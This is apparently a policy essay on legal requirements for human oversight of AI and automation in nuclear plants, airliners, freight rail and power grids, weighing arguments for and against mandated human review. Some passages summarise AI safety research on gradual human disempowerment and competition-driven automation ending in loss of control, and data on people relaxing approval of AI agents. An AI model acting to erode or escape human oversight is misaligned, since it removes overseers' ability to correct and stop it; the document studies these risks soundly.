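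How much a plant can reduce its human role depends on what happens in an accident if nobody intervenes. At an "interaction-dependent" plant, the safety case depends on operator action, and senior operators must supervise the others. At a "self-reliant-mitigation" plant, the design meets the safety criteria without human action. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, another law firm's summary, explains that the second kind may use "generally licensed" operators instead of operators the NRC licenses individually. The company trains and qualifies generally licensed operators under a general rule. Software that only made an ordinary reactor run more smoothly would not qualify a plant for this treatment, because the test is how the reactor behaves in an accident.

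The eCFR text of the rule requires both kinds of plant to be designed so that licensed operators can start a shutdown immediately "from their location". Because that wording does not mention a control room, it could allow remote operation. A company that wanted to run a reactor from another site would still have to explain the arrangement in its "concept of operations", a description of the plant that covers which functions are assigned to people and which to automation, and how the two would manage an emergency together.

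Existing plants such as Diablo Canyon hold licences under the older rules, so the fixed table still applies to them. PG&E's AI search tool doesn't reduce the number of licensed operators the plant needs on shift.

### Airliners

Airline rules in the United States and Europe require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Two pilots can share the workload and check each other's actions, and if one falls ill, the other can land. Earlier automation reduced the crew to two. Many airliners once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that the new generation of jets could fly safely without one, and the job gradually disappeared.

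Manufacturers have since proposed going further. They believe cockpit automation already allows one pilot to fly long stretches of the cruise alone while the other sleeps, according to the final report of a study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations, and it could lead to a second step in which a single pilot flies the whole trip. Present rules already let a pilot take an occasional short nap in the seat, leaving one person awake at the controls. The proposal would make this routine, with the resting pilot outside the cockpit.

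The study concluded that, with current cockpit designs, "an equivalent level of safety" between single-pilot cruise and today's two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), present technology could not adequately reduce the risks of pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

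Some headlines overstated this finding. EASA did not show that single-pilot cruise would cause more accidents, and the report limits its conclusion to existing cockpits and the research the team was able to do. But the two-pilot crew is the established standard, so the manufacturers needed positive evidence to change it, and the study did not provide it. If EASA had instead required proof that one pilot was dangerous, the same results might have led to the opposite decision.

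EASA paused its single-pilot research in June 2025, which left the two-pilot requirement in place. FLYING's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research* reports that further progress depends on "smart cockpits" that automate more functions and monitor crew performance, and on more research into incapacitation and fatigue. The automation in such a cockpit would do some of the monitoring that a second pilot does now.

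### Freight trains

American railroads cut their crews from around five people per train in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. An engineer drives, and a conductor is in charge of the crew and the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical failures. No federal rule specifically set a minimum crew size until April 2024, when the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued one. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, describes the rule in detail.

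The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) requires two people on board by default, with exceptions. Smaller railroads that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue after notifying the FRA, even with hazardous cargo. Smaller railroads may also start new one-person operations if the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval before running one-person trains, as does any railroad that wants to start moving hazardous materials with one person. The rule does not apply to trains under the command of a remote control operator.

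To get approval, a railroad must submit a risk assessment and convince the FRA that its plan is "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. Once approved, the railroad must report safety data from its one-person trains every year.

Small railroads that use the simpler route have to fit the locomotive with an alerter, a device that monitors the engineer's activity. If it detects none for a set time, it sounds alarms, and if the engineer still doesn't respond, it stops the train. An alerter can substitute for a colleague when the engineer collapses, but not when someone has to set hand brakes along the train or tell firefighters what is in the tank cars.

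#### What the regulator knew

The FRA began work on crew size after a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 and its cargo of crude oil exploded, killing 47 people. Five months later, another oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from getting worse. The agency proposed a two-person rule in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019 for lack of evidence. A different appeals court struck down the withdrawal, and the agency proposed a new two-person rule in 2022. More than 98.5% of roughly 13,500 public comments supported the 2022 proposal.

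The Eleventh Circuit's judges identified at least four grounds for the final rule:

- Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022.
- Six research reports, five of which the FRA had sponsored, examined the mental demands on crews and the way that engineers and conductors work together.
- Positive train control, an automatic system that is meant to prevent collisions and speeding, still suffered outages and malfunctions. The FRA counted eight safety functions of a conductor that it does not perform.
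- Railroad workers and others gave first-hand accounts of accidents that a second person had prevented. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not respond to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and warned the child off.

The FRA had no comparison of accident rates for trains with one and two people on board. It admitted in 2016 that it had no reliable statistics either way, and in 2019 that it knew of no one-person accident that a second crew member would have avoided. Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented from the 2026 ruling, pointed out that the FRA had still not identified one. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The trains at Casselton had crews of two and three, so that accident showed at most that extra people are useful after an accident. The FRA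 also did not connect the rise in human-factor accidents to crew size.

Some of this gap was avoidable. After a fatal passenger derailment in 2015, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FRA's accident form record how many people were in the controlling cab, and that the agency use that data to evaluate its crew size rules. The form already recorded how many crew were on the train. But even perfect records might not have settled the question, because the largest railroads used at least two people on all their main lines. One-person trains ran mostly on small railroads, where routes and speeds are different, so a simple comparison could easily have been misleading.

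The cost estimate had a similar omission. The FRA put the cost of the rule at $6.6 million over ten years but left out the second crew member's wages, reasoning that railroads with two-person crews would not have to change anything. Branch considered this a serious flaw. For a railroad that hopes to cut its crews, those wages are the main cost of the rule.

#### The ruling and what has happened since

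On 11 August 2026 the court upheld the rule by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, for the majority, held that the agency could act on research, testimony and informed prediction, without waiting for accident statistics on one-person trains. Major rail accidents are rare, so those statistics might take many years to accumulate. She cited an earlier decision that an agency need not wait for harm to occur before acting to prevent it.

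That reasoning would help any regulator that wanted to require human oversight of AI in an industry where disasters are rare. The judges decided only whether the FRA had acted reasonably and within its powers, not whether two-person crews are safer, and they deferred to the agency on reasonableness. The same deference could protect a later administration that repealed the rule on the same thin evidence, provided it explained its decision.

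Repeal looks unlikely for now. The Trump administration defended the rule in court, and the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, publicly thanked it. The railroads were considering their options after the ruling, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline wrongly says the challenge succeeded. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the rule, suggests in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that they could ask the full appeals court to rehear the case and then try the Supreme Court. The rule was still in force in early December 2026.

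Congress may write the requirement into law, which would make it harder for a future FRA to withdraw. In May a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which would require two-person crews, to a large transport bill (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). President Trump backed the measure while seeking union support for his party in the midterm elections. Congress had not finished the transport bill when the Senate voted in August to extend the existing law to 11 December (Jeans-Gail, *Senate Manages to Fumble Punting on Extension of Rail & Transit*, 2026).

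The same administration has proposed removing a different safeguard. In May 2024 the FRA also adopted rules requiring railroads to run agency-approved programmes to certify their dispatchers, who direct train movements, and the employees who work on signals. On 15 May 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed to rescind the signal rule in response to petitions for reconsideration. It also proposed to revoke the dispatcher rule. The American Train Dispatchers Association (2026) objected that dispatchers are among the most safety-critical employees on the railroad. TTD, a coalition of transport unions, argues in *FRA Should Reverse Efforts to Gut Certification Standards* (2026) that the rules followed a directive from Congress and a review which found that both jobs need proper training and certification.

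If both proposals succeed, federal law will require a second person on most freight trains but will no longer require certification for dispatchers, who authorize train movements. Of all railway workers, dispatchers have the job most like a grid operator's, and railways would probably give them software that plans train movements before installing it in the cab.

### The power grid

Grid rules rely on operator certification and have no equivalent of the two-person crew. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage network. Organisations that balance supply and demand, operate transmission lines or coordinate reliability across a region must fill their real-time operating positions with people who have passed a NERC exam. Those people keep the credential through continuing education, part of it in simulations. The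 standards do not cover most local distribution lines, where many automatic reclosers operate.

The standards also require transmission operators and regional coordinators to assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes, according to a report on control room tools by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They use a program called real-time contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of one piece of equipment after another and lists the failures that would overload something else. The program is an established example of software that advises a certified person. Because the assessment is due whether or not the program has raised an alarm, operators have a reason to notice if the program has stopped working.

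The need for that became obvious on 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A software fault had disabled the alarms at an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that their system was failing. The joint US–Canadian task force found that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have stopped the blackout from spreading, but nobody did this.

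Cutting load, or load shedding, means deliberately disconnecting customers to save the rest of the network. The decision is unpleasant for an individual to make because the harm is immediate and the blackout it prevents never happens. The task force therefore recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation. Today's NERC standards require transmission operators to act, or instruct others to act, when reliability is at risk. Those instructed must obey unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. Emergency plans must also include manual load shedding by operators, in addition to the relays that shed load automatically when the grid's frequency drops.

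This kind of authority could matter more as control rooms adopt AI. An operator who disconnects a city against the software's advice, or refuses a cut it proposed, can't defend the decision afterwards by citing the software's recommendation, as one who followed it could, and has only their own judgement to rely on. The grid standards are much more specific than the EU's AI Act about what authority a person needs in an emergency and who has to obey.

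So far the industry's guidance on AI in control rooms consists mainly of discussion papers, which don't have the force of reliability standards. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes decision support systems that could give operators real-time recommendations and help them decide faster during critical moments. NERC has also published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, it places the new tools in the context of an increasingly complex power system.

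The existing standards for operators apply whether or not the control room uses AI, but they don't regulate how operators interact with the software. An operator who accepted every AI recommendation without thinking could still hold a valid credential and complete every assessment on time.

### How the devices compare

These industries use five devices to keep capable people in charge, and the evidence for them is uneven.

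| Device | Where regulators use it | Evidence of a safety effect |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Reactor shifts, airliners, freight trains | Research on workload and first-hand accounts; for trains, no accident data that isolate crew size |
| Licence or certificate | Reactor operators, grid operators, some rail staff | Hard to measure where everyone doing the job must have one |
| Training and recent practice | Reactor and grid operators | Simulators can measure performance; the link to accidents is indirect |
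| Protected authority | Grid operators who cut load | Analysis of the 2003 blackout supports the action, less clearly the protection |
| Demonstration before staff cuts | Part 53, EASA's study, the train crew rule | Not a safeguard in itself, but forces someone to produce evidence |

Headcount is the easiest of these requirements for an inspector to check and probably the hardest to erode gradually, since a missing pilot is obvious. Its benefit depends on what the extra person does. The dispute over single-pilot cruise was mainly about this, because a second pilot who is asleep cannot cross-check the first. Two operators in an AI-equipped control room would satisfy a headcount rule, but the second might add very little if both trusted the same screen.

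A licence shows that its holder could do the job when it was issued, so it becomes weaker evidence of skill unless the holder keeps practising. Counting training hours only partly solves this, because an hour of slides may earn the same credit as an hour of handling a simulated emergency. The nuclear rules, which require yearly operating tests and a minimum number of recent shifts, are better designed. The tests show whether an operator can handle a particular failure, but only if someone thought to simulate it. Adapting them to AI would be fairly simple, since the simulator could give operators wrong advice and record how they respond.

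The evidence for protected authority is closer to a measured effect, because investigators could calculate what shedding load would have achieved in the 2003 blackout. But authority only helps operators who have accurate information. The Ohio operators failed to act mainly because they did not know how serious the situation was, and protection from retaliation would not have changed that.

Requiring a company to demonstrate safety before it cuts staff leaves the research to whoever wants the change, who will usually have the money and data to do it. But the requirement can also entrench a staffing arrangement that nobody ever tested. A railroad must now show that a one-person crew is as safe as a two-person crew, even though the FRA could not show that the second person improves safety. Yearly reports from any railroad that succeeds would begin to provide the missing evidence.

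EASA's study and the train crew rule also both use the existing two-person crew as a baseline. Many industries adopting AI have no standard crew size to compare against. US federal safety rules for chemical plants, for instance, do not set a minimum crew, so a regulator who wanted to apply an "as safe or safer" test there would first have to decide which staffing level the AI had to match.

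## The case for requiring human review by law

In an industry that has never had a required crew, supporters of a law keeping people in charge of AI have to make the case from scratch. Three groups with little else in common do so. Legislators such as Jerry McNerney, who wrote both California bills, worry mainly about machine errors. The utility unions behind SB 1011 share that worry and also want to protect their members' jobs. Some AI safety researchers, who seldom write about power plants, expect competition to push people out of decisions throughout the economy.

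In a statement included in the California Senate privacy committee's April 2026 analysis of SB 1011, McNerney accepted that AI could make the grid more efficient and speed up the response to wildfires. But AI also "hallucinates", producing false output that can look sound, and he argued that without human oversight such mistakes could wreck equipment, black out thousands of homes or endanger lives. In the same analysis, the California Federation of Labor Unions feared that utilities, which already use AI tools to search documents, would extend AI to operational decisions before anyone had set rules, and that a small error in a map or a system record could then lead to a wildfire or an undetected gas leak.

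Four separate arguments support a legal requirement, and they don't all support the same one.

### Situations outside the system's training

The union federation expects AI errors particularly when a system operates outside its training data or in new conditions. The full argument is that an AI system's good record covers only situations like those it has already handled, and a power grid will sooner or later face a different one, such as a storm that takes out an unusual combination of lines during repairs. A trained person who understands the grid can work out what to do, so the law should make sure that such a person is there and able to act.

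The most useful evidence that people can improvise comes from airliners, which have relied on heavy automation for decades. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites a working group of regulators and industry, which found that 20% of flights have an aircraft malfunction that requires the crew to intervene. In most cases the crew recovers smoothly, but hardly anyone collects data on how. Accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of crashes, and Uber, when it was planning air taxis, reasoned from pilot error that full autonomy would be the safest way to fly. Holbrook and colleagues object that accident files leave out the occasions when people succeeded.

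The pilots' union ALPA estimated in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that crews intervene more than 157,000 times for each accident that human error contributes to. Between 2007 and 2016, jets worldwide completed about 629,000 flights for every accident. If crews dealt with a malfunction on 20% of those flights, they did so about 126,000 times per accident. Human error plays a part in about 80% of accidents, and dividing 126,000 by 0.8 gives the union's figure.

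The arithmetic is sound, and the ratio shows that malfunctions needing a person are routine, which nobody could learn from accident records alone. It doesn't show that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents, because many of the malfunctions were presumably minor, and in some cases the crew probably followed a checklist that software could also follow.

Individual cases show more clearly how pilots improvise. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. On Qantas Flight 72, the aircraft twice pitched down sharply without a command from the pilots. One of its three sensor units was sending false readings, and a design flaw in the flight control software let them through even though the other two units were healthy.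 On Qantas Flight 32, an engine burst and damaged the controls that roll the aircraft. The pilots worked out what still worked, used the two outer engines to keep the thrust even and an inner one to control speed, and landed safely.

Sarter and colleagues chose these accidents because the crews had done well, so the cases can't show how often crews do well. The same report describes a simulator study in which startled pilots took about five seconds longer on average to abandon a landing, regardless of their experience.

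The best objection is that automation erodes the skill the argument depends on. The Flight Safety Foundation reported a comment from a conference audience that airlines expect crews to take over by hand in any malfunction, but normally require them to use the automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. An operator who has spent ten years approving an AI's switching proposals might handle an unusual storm no better than the software. AI systems may also become better than people at handling unfamiliar situations.

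Supporters can reply that the person does not have to be better than the software overall, as long as the two tend to fail in different situations. The law can also require practice, as the nuclear rules do with yearly operating tests. This is a good reply, but it means the argument from unfamiliar situations supports the power to override, regular practice and a manual fallback more directly than it supports a duty to approve each output. On Qantas 72, the pilots helped because they could fly the aircraft themselves. An approval step would have been useless because computers adjust the control surfaces continuously.

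### Accidents that cost society more than the company

Suppose a company uses AI to run a plant and employs operators to check it. The operators cost $4 million a year and lower the yearly risk of a major accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost society $1,000 million, of which the company would bear only $200 million. Neighbours, customers and public services would bear the rest. On these invented figures, the operators reduce the company's expected losses by only $2 million a year, so it could sensibly decide not to employ them, even though that would raise everyone else's expected losses by $8 million a year.

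| Millions of dollars a year | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accident costs the operators prevent | 1% of 200 = 2 | 1% of 1,000 = 10 |
| Cost of the operators | 4 | 4 |
| Net result of keeping them | −2 | +6 |

The company saves $2 million a year by cutting the operators, and society as a whole loses $6 million. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The company can make this decision without being reckless or mistaken about the risk. A law requiring the operators would reverse it.

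Experience is also unlikely to correct it. Over ten years the company would save $40 million in wages, and the cut would have roughly a 90% chance of causing no accident. The managers would probably conclude that the operators had never been necessary, and other companies might copy them.

The weak point is the assumption that operators lower the yearly risk of an accident by one percentage point. If they lowered it by less than 0.4 points, they would prevent less than $4 million of damage a year, and requiring them would leave society worse off. If they lowered it by more than 2 points, the company would keep them without a law. The law helps only between those values, and a regulator can't easily find out whether a real plant falls between them, because even a full percentage point means only one fewer accident per plant in a century. The Federal Railroad Administration faced the same difficulty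 when it had no accident data to show what a second crew member achieves.

A defender of mandates can answer that an uncertain benefit still has value, and that one possible mistake is more expensive than the other. With these figures, requiring useless operators wastes $4 million a year, while going without operators who would lower the risk by one point costs a net $6 million. On that comparison alone, the requirement is worthwhile if the operators have more than a 40% chance of achieving the full one-point reduction. But that chance may well be lower if reviewers merely click "approve", so the argument depends heavily on whether they catch errors.

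Economists would also object that an externality is a reason to make the company pay for the harm, for example through liability, and doesn't by itself justify telling it whom to employ. The case for a mandate is stronger where a company could not pay for the damage even if a court ordered it to.

### Competition against the careful company

The managers might decide to keep the operators anyway because they care about the neighbours. According to a further argument, they could not do so for long if their rivals chose differently:

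1. AI comes to do more and more of the work faster and more cheaply than people.
2. Human checks add cost and delay.
3. A company that drops the checks can therefore charge less or act sooner than one that keeps them.
4. Customers and investors can't see the difference in risk, so the careful company loses business until it drops the checks too.

A law that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage. In the example, each company would pay the $4 million, and none could undercut the others by saving it.

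In the AI safety paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people's interests largely because they need people's work. If AI replaced that work, people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system deliberately seized power. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until the more careful companies are no longer viable. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill once they believe AI will take it over. A utility could therefore run short of capable operators before the software was ready to replace them.

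Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) explains why one company's good intentions might make no difference. Critch imagines a "production web", a network of companies that automate their management, trade with one another ever faster, and eventually operate without people. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the result is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If competition works like this, persuading one company to keep its human operators achieves little, and someone has to change the conditions that all the companies face. Critch's stories end in human extinction, but a legislator can doubt that ending and still accept the point about competition.

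Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often resisted or redirected technologies. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Supporters of mandates can accept Jedlička's criticism, because a bill sponsored by unions is an example of the resistance he has in mind, and the competition argument is a prediction about what happens without such laws.

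Kulveit and colleagues themselves raise a more awkward objection. They list mandatory human oversight among the possible remedies but expect such measures to be mostly "stopgaps". The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that adopt it may lose ground to countries that don't. In one of Critch's versions, governments with strict rules loosen them for that reason. How far this applies depends on the industry, since a chemical company can build its next plant abroad but a Californian grid company can't move its lines out of the state. Kulveit and colleagues also think stopgaps may be important steps towards something better, which is a reasonable case for a mandate, though a more modest one than its sponsors usually make.

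### What companies have done without a rule

American freight railroads provide the longest test so far of the competition argument's prediction. They cut their crews to two people long before any federal rule set a minimum, which fits the prediction. But the largest railroads then kept two-person crews on their main lines for decades, although one-person crews would have been cheaper. Union contracts were probably part of the reason, so the railroads were not entirely free to cut further.

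Electric utilities have so far been more cautious with AI than the argument suggests. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that leaders from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company told a 2026 industry conference that success with AI would depend on trust, repeatable results and human oversight. Speakers on a public panel have reason to sound careful, but a consultancy's findings are similar. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports fast adoption in forecasting and planning but only limited use of AI for real-time autonomous control. It attributes the limits partly to regulatory risk, so the caution is not entirely voluntary.

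In a 2026 survey that S&P Global describes, however, utilities and oil and gas companies had invested in autonomous, agentic AI faster than other industries had. This spending doesn't show that companies have removed the people who check these tools, but the Fadhili gas plant did cautiously give AI agents direct control.

The most detailed measurements of how people supervise AI agents come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had moved from approving actions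 in advance towards watching and stepping in. In a separate sample of actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. The share was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

Programmers can undo most mistakes, and Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample irreversible, so the figures don't apply directly to a plant where a wrong action can start a fire. They do suggest that people give up routine approval as they gain confidence, even when no competitor forces them to, though not that they stop supervising altogether.

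Much of the difference between industries probably comes from how much competition they face. A utility that owns the only wires in its area can't lose customers to a rival with fewer operators, though it may still cut operators to save money. Gas processors, chemical makers, railways and generators that sell into power markets are more exposed to competition. The competition argument is therefore weakest for the grid companies that SB 1011 mainly covered. It may also be too early to judge the argument, since it concerns AI that clearly outperforms people at running such systems, and few control rooms have had such AI for long.

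### Someone who can answer for the system and stop it

The argument from answerability, unlike the arguments so far, would still apply if AI became reliably safer on its own than with people checking it. On this view, decisions that can kill people or cut off a city need someone who can be asked for reasons, can be held responsible and has the power to stop what is happening. Software can't be held responsible in that sense, so a person must have that role, whatever the average error rate.

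Engineers and lawyers have both made versions of this argument. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), which proposes control room software, holds that running a grid requires responsibility, accountability and explainability, and that only humans can reasonably provide them "today". Better software might one day explain its decisions, but it would be no easier to discipline. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, identifies a more permanent reason behind the EU's AI Act, which draws on 2019 ethics guidelines that put respect for human autonomy first. On this view, people should keep the final say over how AI is used, even where its abilities exceed theirs.

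Load shedding shows why requiring human review by law has some appeal. When a grid is about to collapse, someone has to decide which customers lose power. An AI system might find the smallest cut that saves the network, but that cut could fall on a hospital district or on the same poor neighbourhood as last time. Deciding where to cut is partly a question of fairness, and residents can reasonably expect an official to defend the choice.

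Critics reply that people can't properly oversee a system that is better than they are. *In Principle* acknowledges this objection and accepts that ensuring a person understands what is happening may slow or even halt many AI systems. A harder problem is that human review could make outages more frequent. Suppose the software alone would cause one major outage in ten years, but the software with an operator able to overrule it would cause two, because operators sometimes reject good advice. Anyone who holds the answerability argument consistently has to accept the extra outage. McNerney and the unions do not go that far, since they argue publicly that oversight makes the grid safer.

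Another objection is that the company could be held accountable instead of an individual reviewer. A utility already answers to regulators and courts, and naming an individual may only create a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control. To prevent this, the April version of SB 1011 would have required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information to judge the AI's output, and authority to reject it without being penalized. It would also have barred workloads and performance targets that made rejection impractical. Holding a reviewer responsible could be fair with those protections, but without them the company's liability is probably the better form of accountability. The remaining argument for human review would then be the need for someone who can stop the system.

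People can be accountable for a system and able to stop it without approving every output. The EU's ethics guidelines include an arrangement called "human in command", in which people decide whether and when to use a system. A named manager with that power and an operator who can halt the system would meet most of the demand for human control.

### The unions' interest in jobs

SB 1011's supporters were open about also wanting to protect jobs. The bill's title included "Workforce Protection", and McNerney told the committee in a statement that California needed to protect power workers from widespread displacement. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that the first version required notice to workers before AI took on a role and retraining before any layoffs. A later California Legislature analysis lists among the sponsors a union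 of engineers and scientists and the California School Employees Association, whose members do not operate power lines. Part of this coalition evidently saw the bill as being about AI and work in general.

The unions argue that protecting jobs also protects the public, because AI could displace the licensed engineers, technical specialists and field staff whose expertise keeps utilities safe. This is plausible for staff whose skills the company would need in an emergency. It isn't true of every job at a utility, and the April text accordingly protected only the employees "needed for the safe, affordable, and reliable provision" of service.

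Pilots' unions have the same mixture of motives. BALPA, the British pilots' union, cites NASA research on how crews contribute to safety while supporting a campaign called "Safety Starts with 2". A union's interest is a good reason to check its claims. ALPA's figure of 157,000 interventions, for example, rests on a 20% figure from a group that included regulators, but the union itself gave the impression that each intervention saved an aircraft. The same caution applies to companies that would save on wages and to suppliers that sell the software. Workers also know the equipment and are often the first people an accident hurts, so their testimony deserves some weight. The externality calculation doesn't depend on who presents it.

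The motive matters more for what goes into the law. A useful test is whether a provision would still be worth having if it saved no jobs. A requirement to retrain workers before laying them off would mostly fail this test, although keeping experienced people might help preserve a manual fallback. Requiring enough reviewers to keep review from becoming "nominal" passes easily, because one person can't judge two hundred proposals a shift. Supporters whose concern is safety should also be willing to let a company cut reviewers once it has shown that the plant is as safe without them, a standard that US railroads now face.

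The parts of SB 1011 that looked most like job protection were also among those that would have made human review effective. Legislators removed the detailed criteria for certain reviews and the duty to show that there were enough staff, to reduce the state's costs and give the regulator more flexibility, according to a California Legislature summary of the amendments. They kept the requirement that a person review and approve high-risk uses, but let the regulator decide whether that person would have the time and authority to reject them.

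## The case that review requirements give false assurance

By May 2026, SB 1011 still required a person to review high-risk AI, but it left a regulator to decide whether that person would have the time and authority to say no. Several legal scholars and social scientists distrust such rules because they think a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable without making it much safer. These critics share the legislators' concern for safety, and most want closer regulation of AI.

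### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee algorithms in settings such as courts, policing and welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result, not every way of supervising a system. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress an official's freedom to disagree with it, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

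His argument runs as follows:

1. Legislators worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or too rigid.
2. They allow officials to use it on condition that a person checks the result or makes the final decision.
3. People cannot reliably do this.
4. The algorithm's defects therefore remain, but the condition has disarmed the objection to using it.
5. When it causes harm, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

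The steps after the third all depend on it, and it is a factual claim. Green argues that all three kinds of policy fail. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a token reviewer approve everything. Letting people overrule an algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases, and American judges have often overruled one to detain defendants it recommended releasing. None of the policies that require "meaningful" involvement defines the term. Explanations meant to help reviewers can also make them trust wrong advice more. Green cites an exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, but he thinks the great majority of the research supports his view.

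He also sees a contradiction in the reviewer's job. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green's main example for the fourth step is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless unless it can change some sentences, and if it can, the court's own worries about accuracy and fairness return.

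The fifth step describes what happened in Detroit after police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, who had been careless but had not chosen the tool. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

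Some steps in this argument have more support than others. Green cites dozens of studies on whether people can judge an algorithm's output. But he relies on cases like these and agencies' public statements to argue that review requirements make agencies more willing to adopt bad systems. He cites no comparison of how many such systems agencies adopt with and without a review requirement, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

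### Evidence before use

Green proposes that an agency justify the whole arrangement, including the human review, before it starts. He does not want to abolish review and let the algorithms run alone. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses however accurate the software is. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much the decision calls for individual judgement and how far rigorous tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

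| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows that it helps |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows that it helps | Only people |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination works. Developers would first run quick experiments on ordinary volunteers to find where the collaboration fails, then test the professionals who will use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's written case before anyone used the system. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep records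 of how staff respond to the algorithm. Green would presume that human review does not work until the agency shows that it does. None of the policies he surveyed required anyone to test people and algorithm together beforehand.

Green wrote about government but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere, and the grid has examples of most of the cases in the table. An automatic recloser makes a simple decision and has a long record, so it can run by itself, and Green warns that too much human involvement in such cases may make the decisions worse. Choosing which district loses power in an emergency needs judgement, even if the software is excellent. A newly bought switching assistant has not yet earned trust in the control room where it will be used. Green's default would leave the switching to the operators until tests showed that the assistant improved their decisions. An approval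 rule is less strict, because it would let the company use the assistant from the first day as long as somebody approved each proposal.

### Adding a person without defining the job

Crootof and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of accidents. Software is fast and consistent but copes badly with surprises, while people cope with surprises but are slow and inconsistent. A law requiring both can just as easily produce the weaknesses of both as the strengths, along with new errors when one hands over to the other. The paper calls a legislator's assumption that the strengths will combine the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists that engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

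Self-driving cars show how requiring human control can give false assurance. The software follows a road well but may not recognise debris on it. A rule could require the person to take over when debris appears, but someone who has not been driving is poorly placed to do that at a moment's notice. US regulators identified 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, leaving a human formally in charge at the moment of collision.

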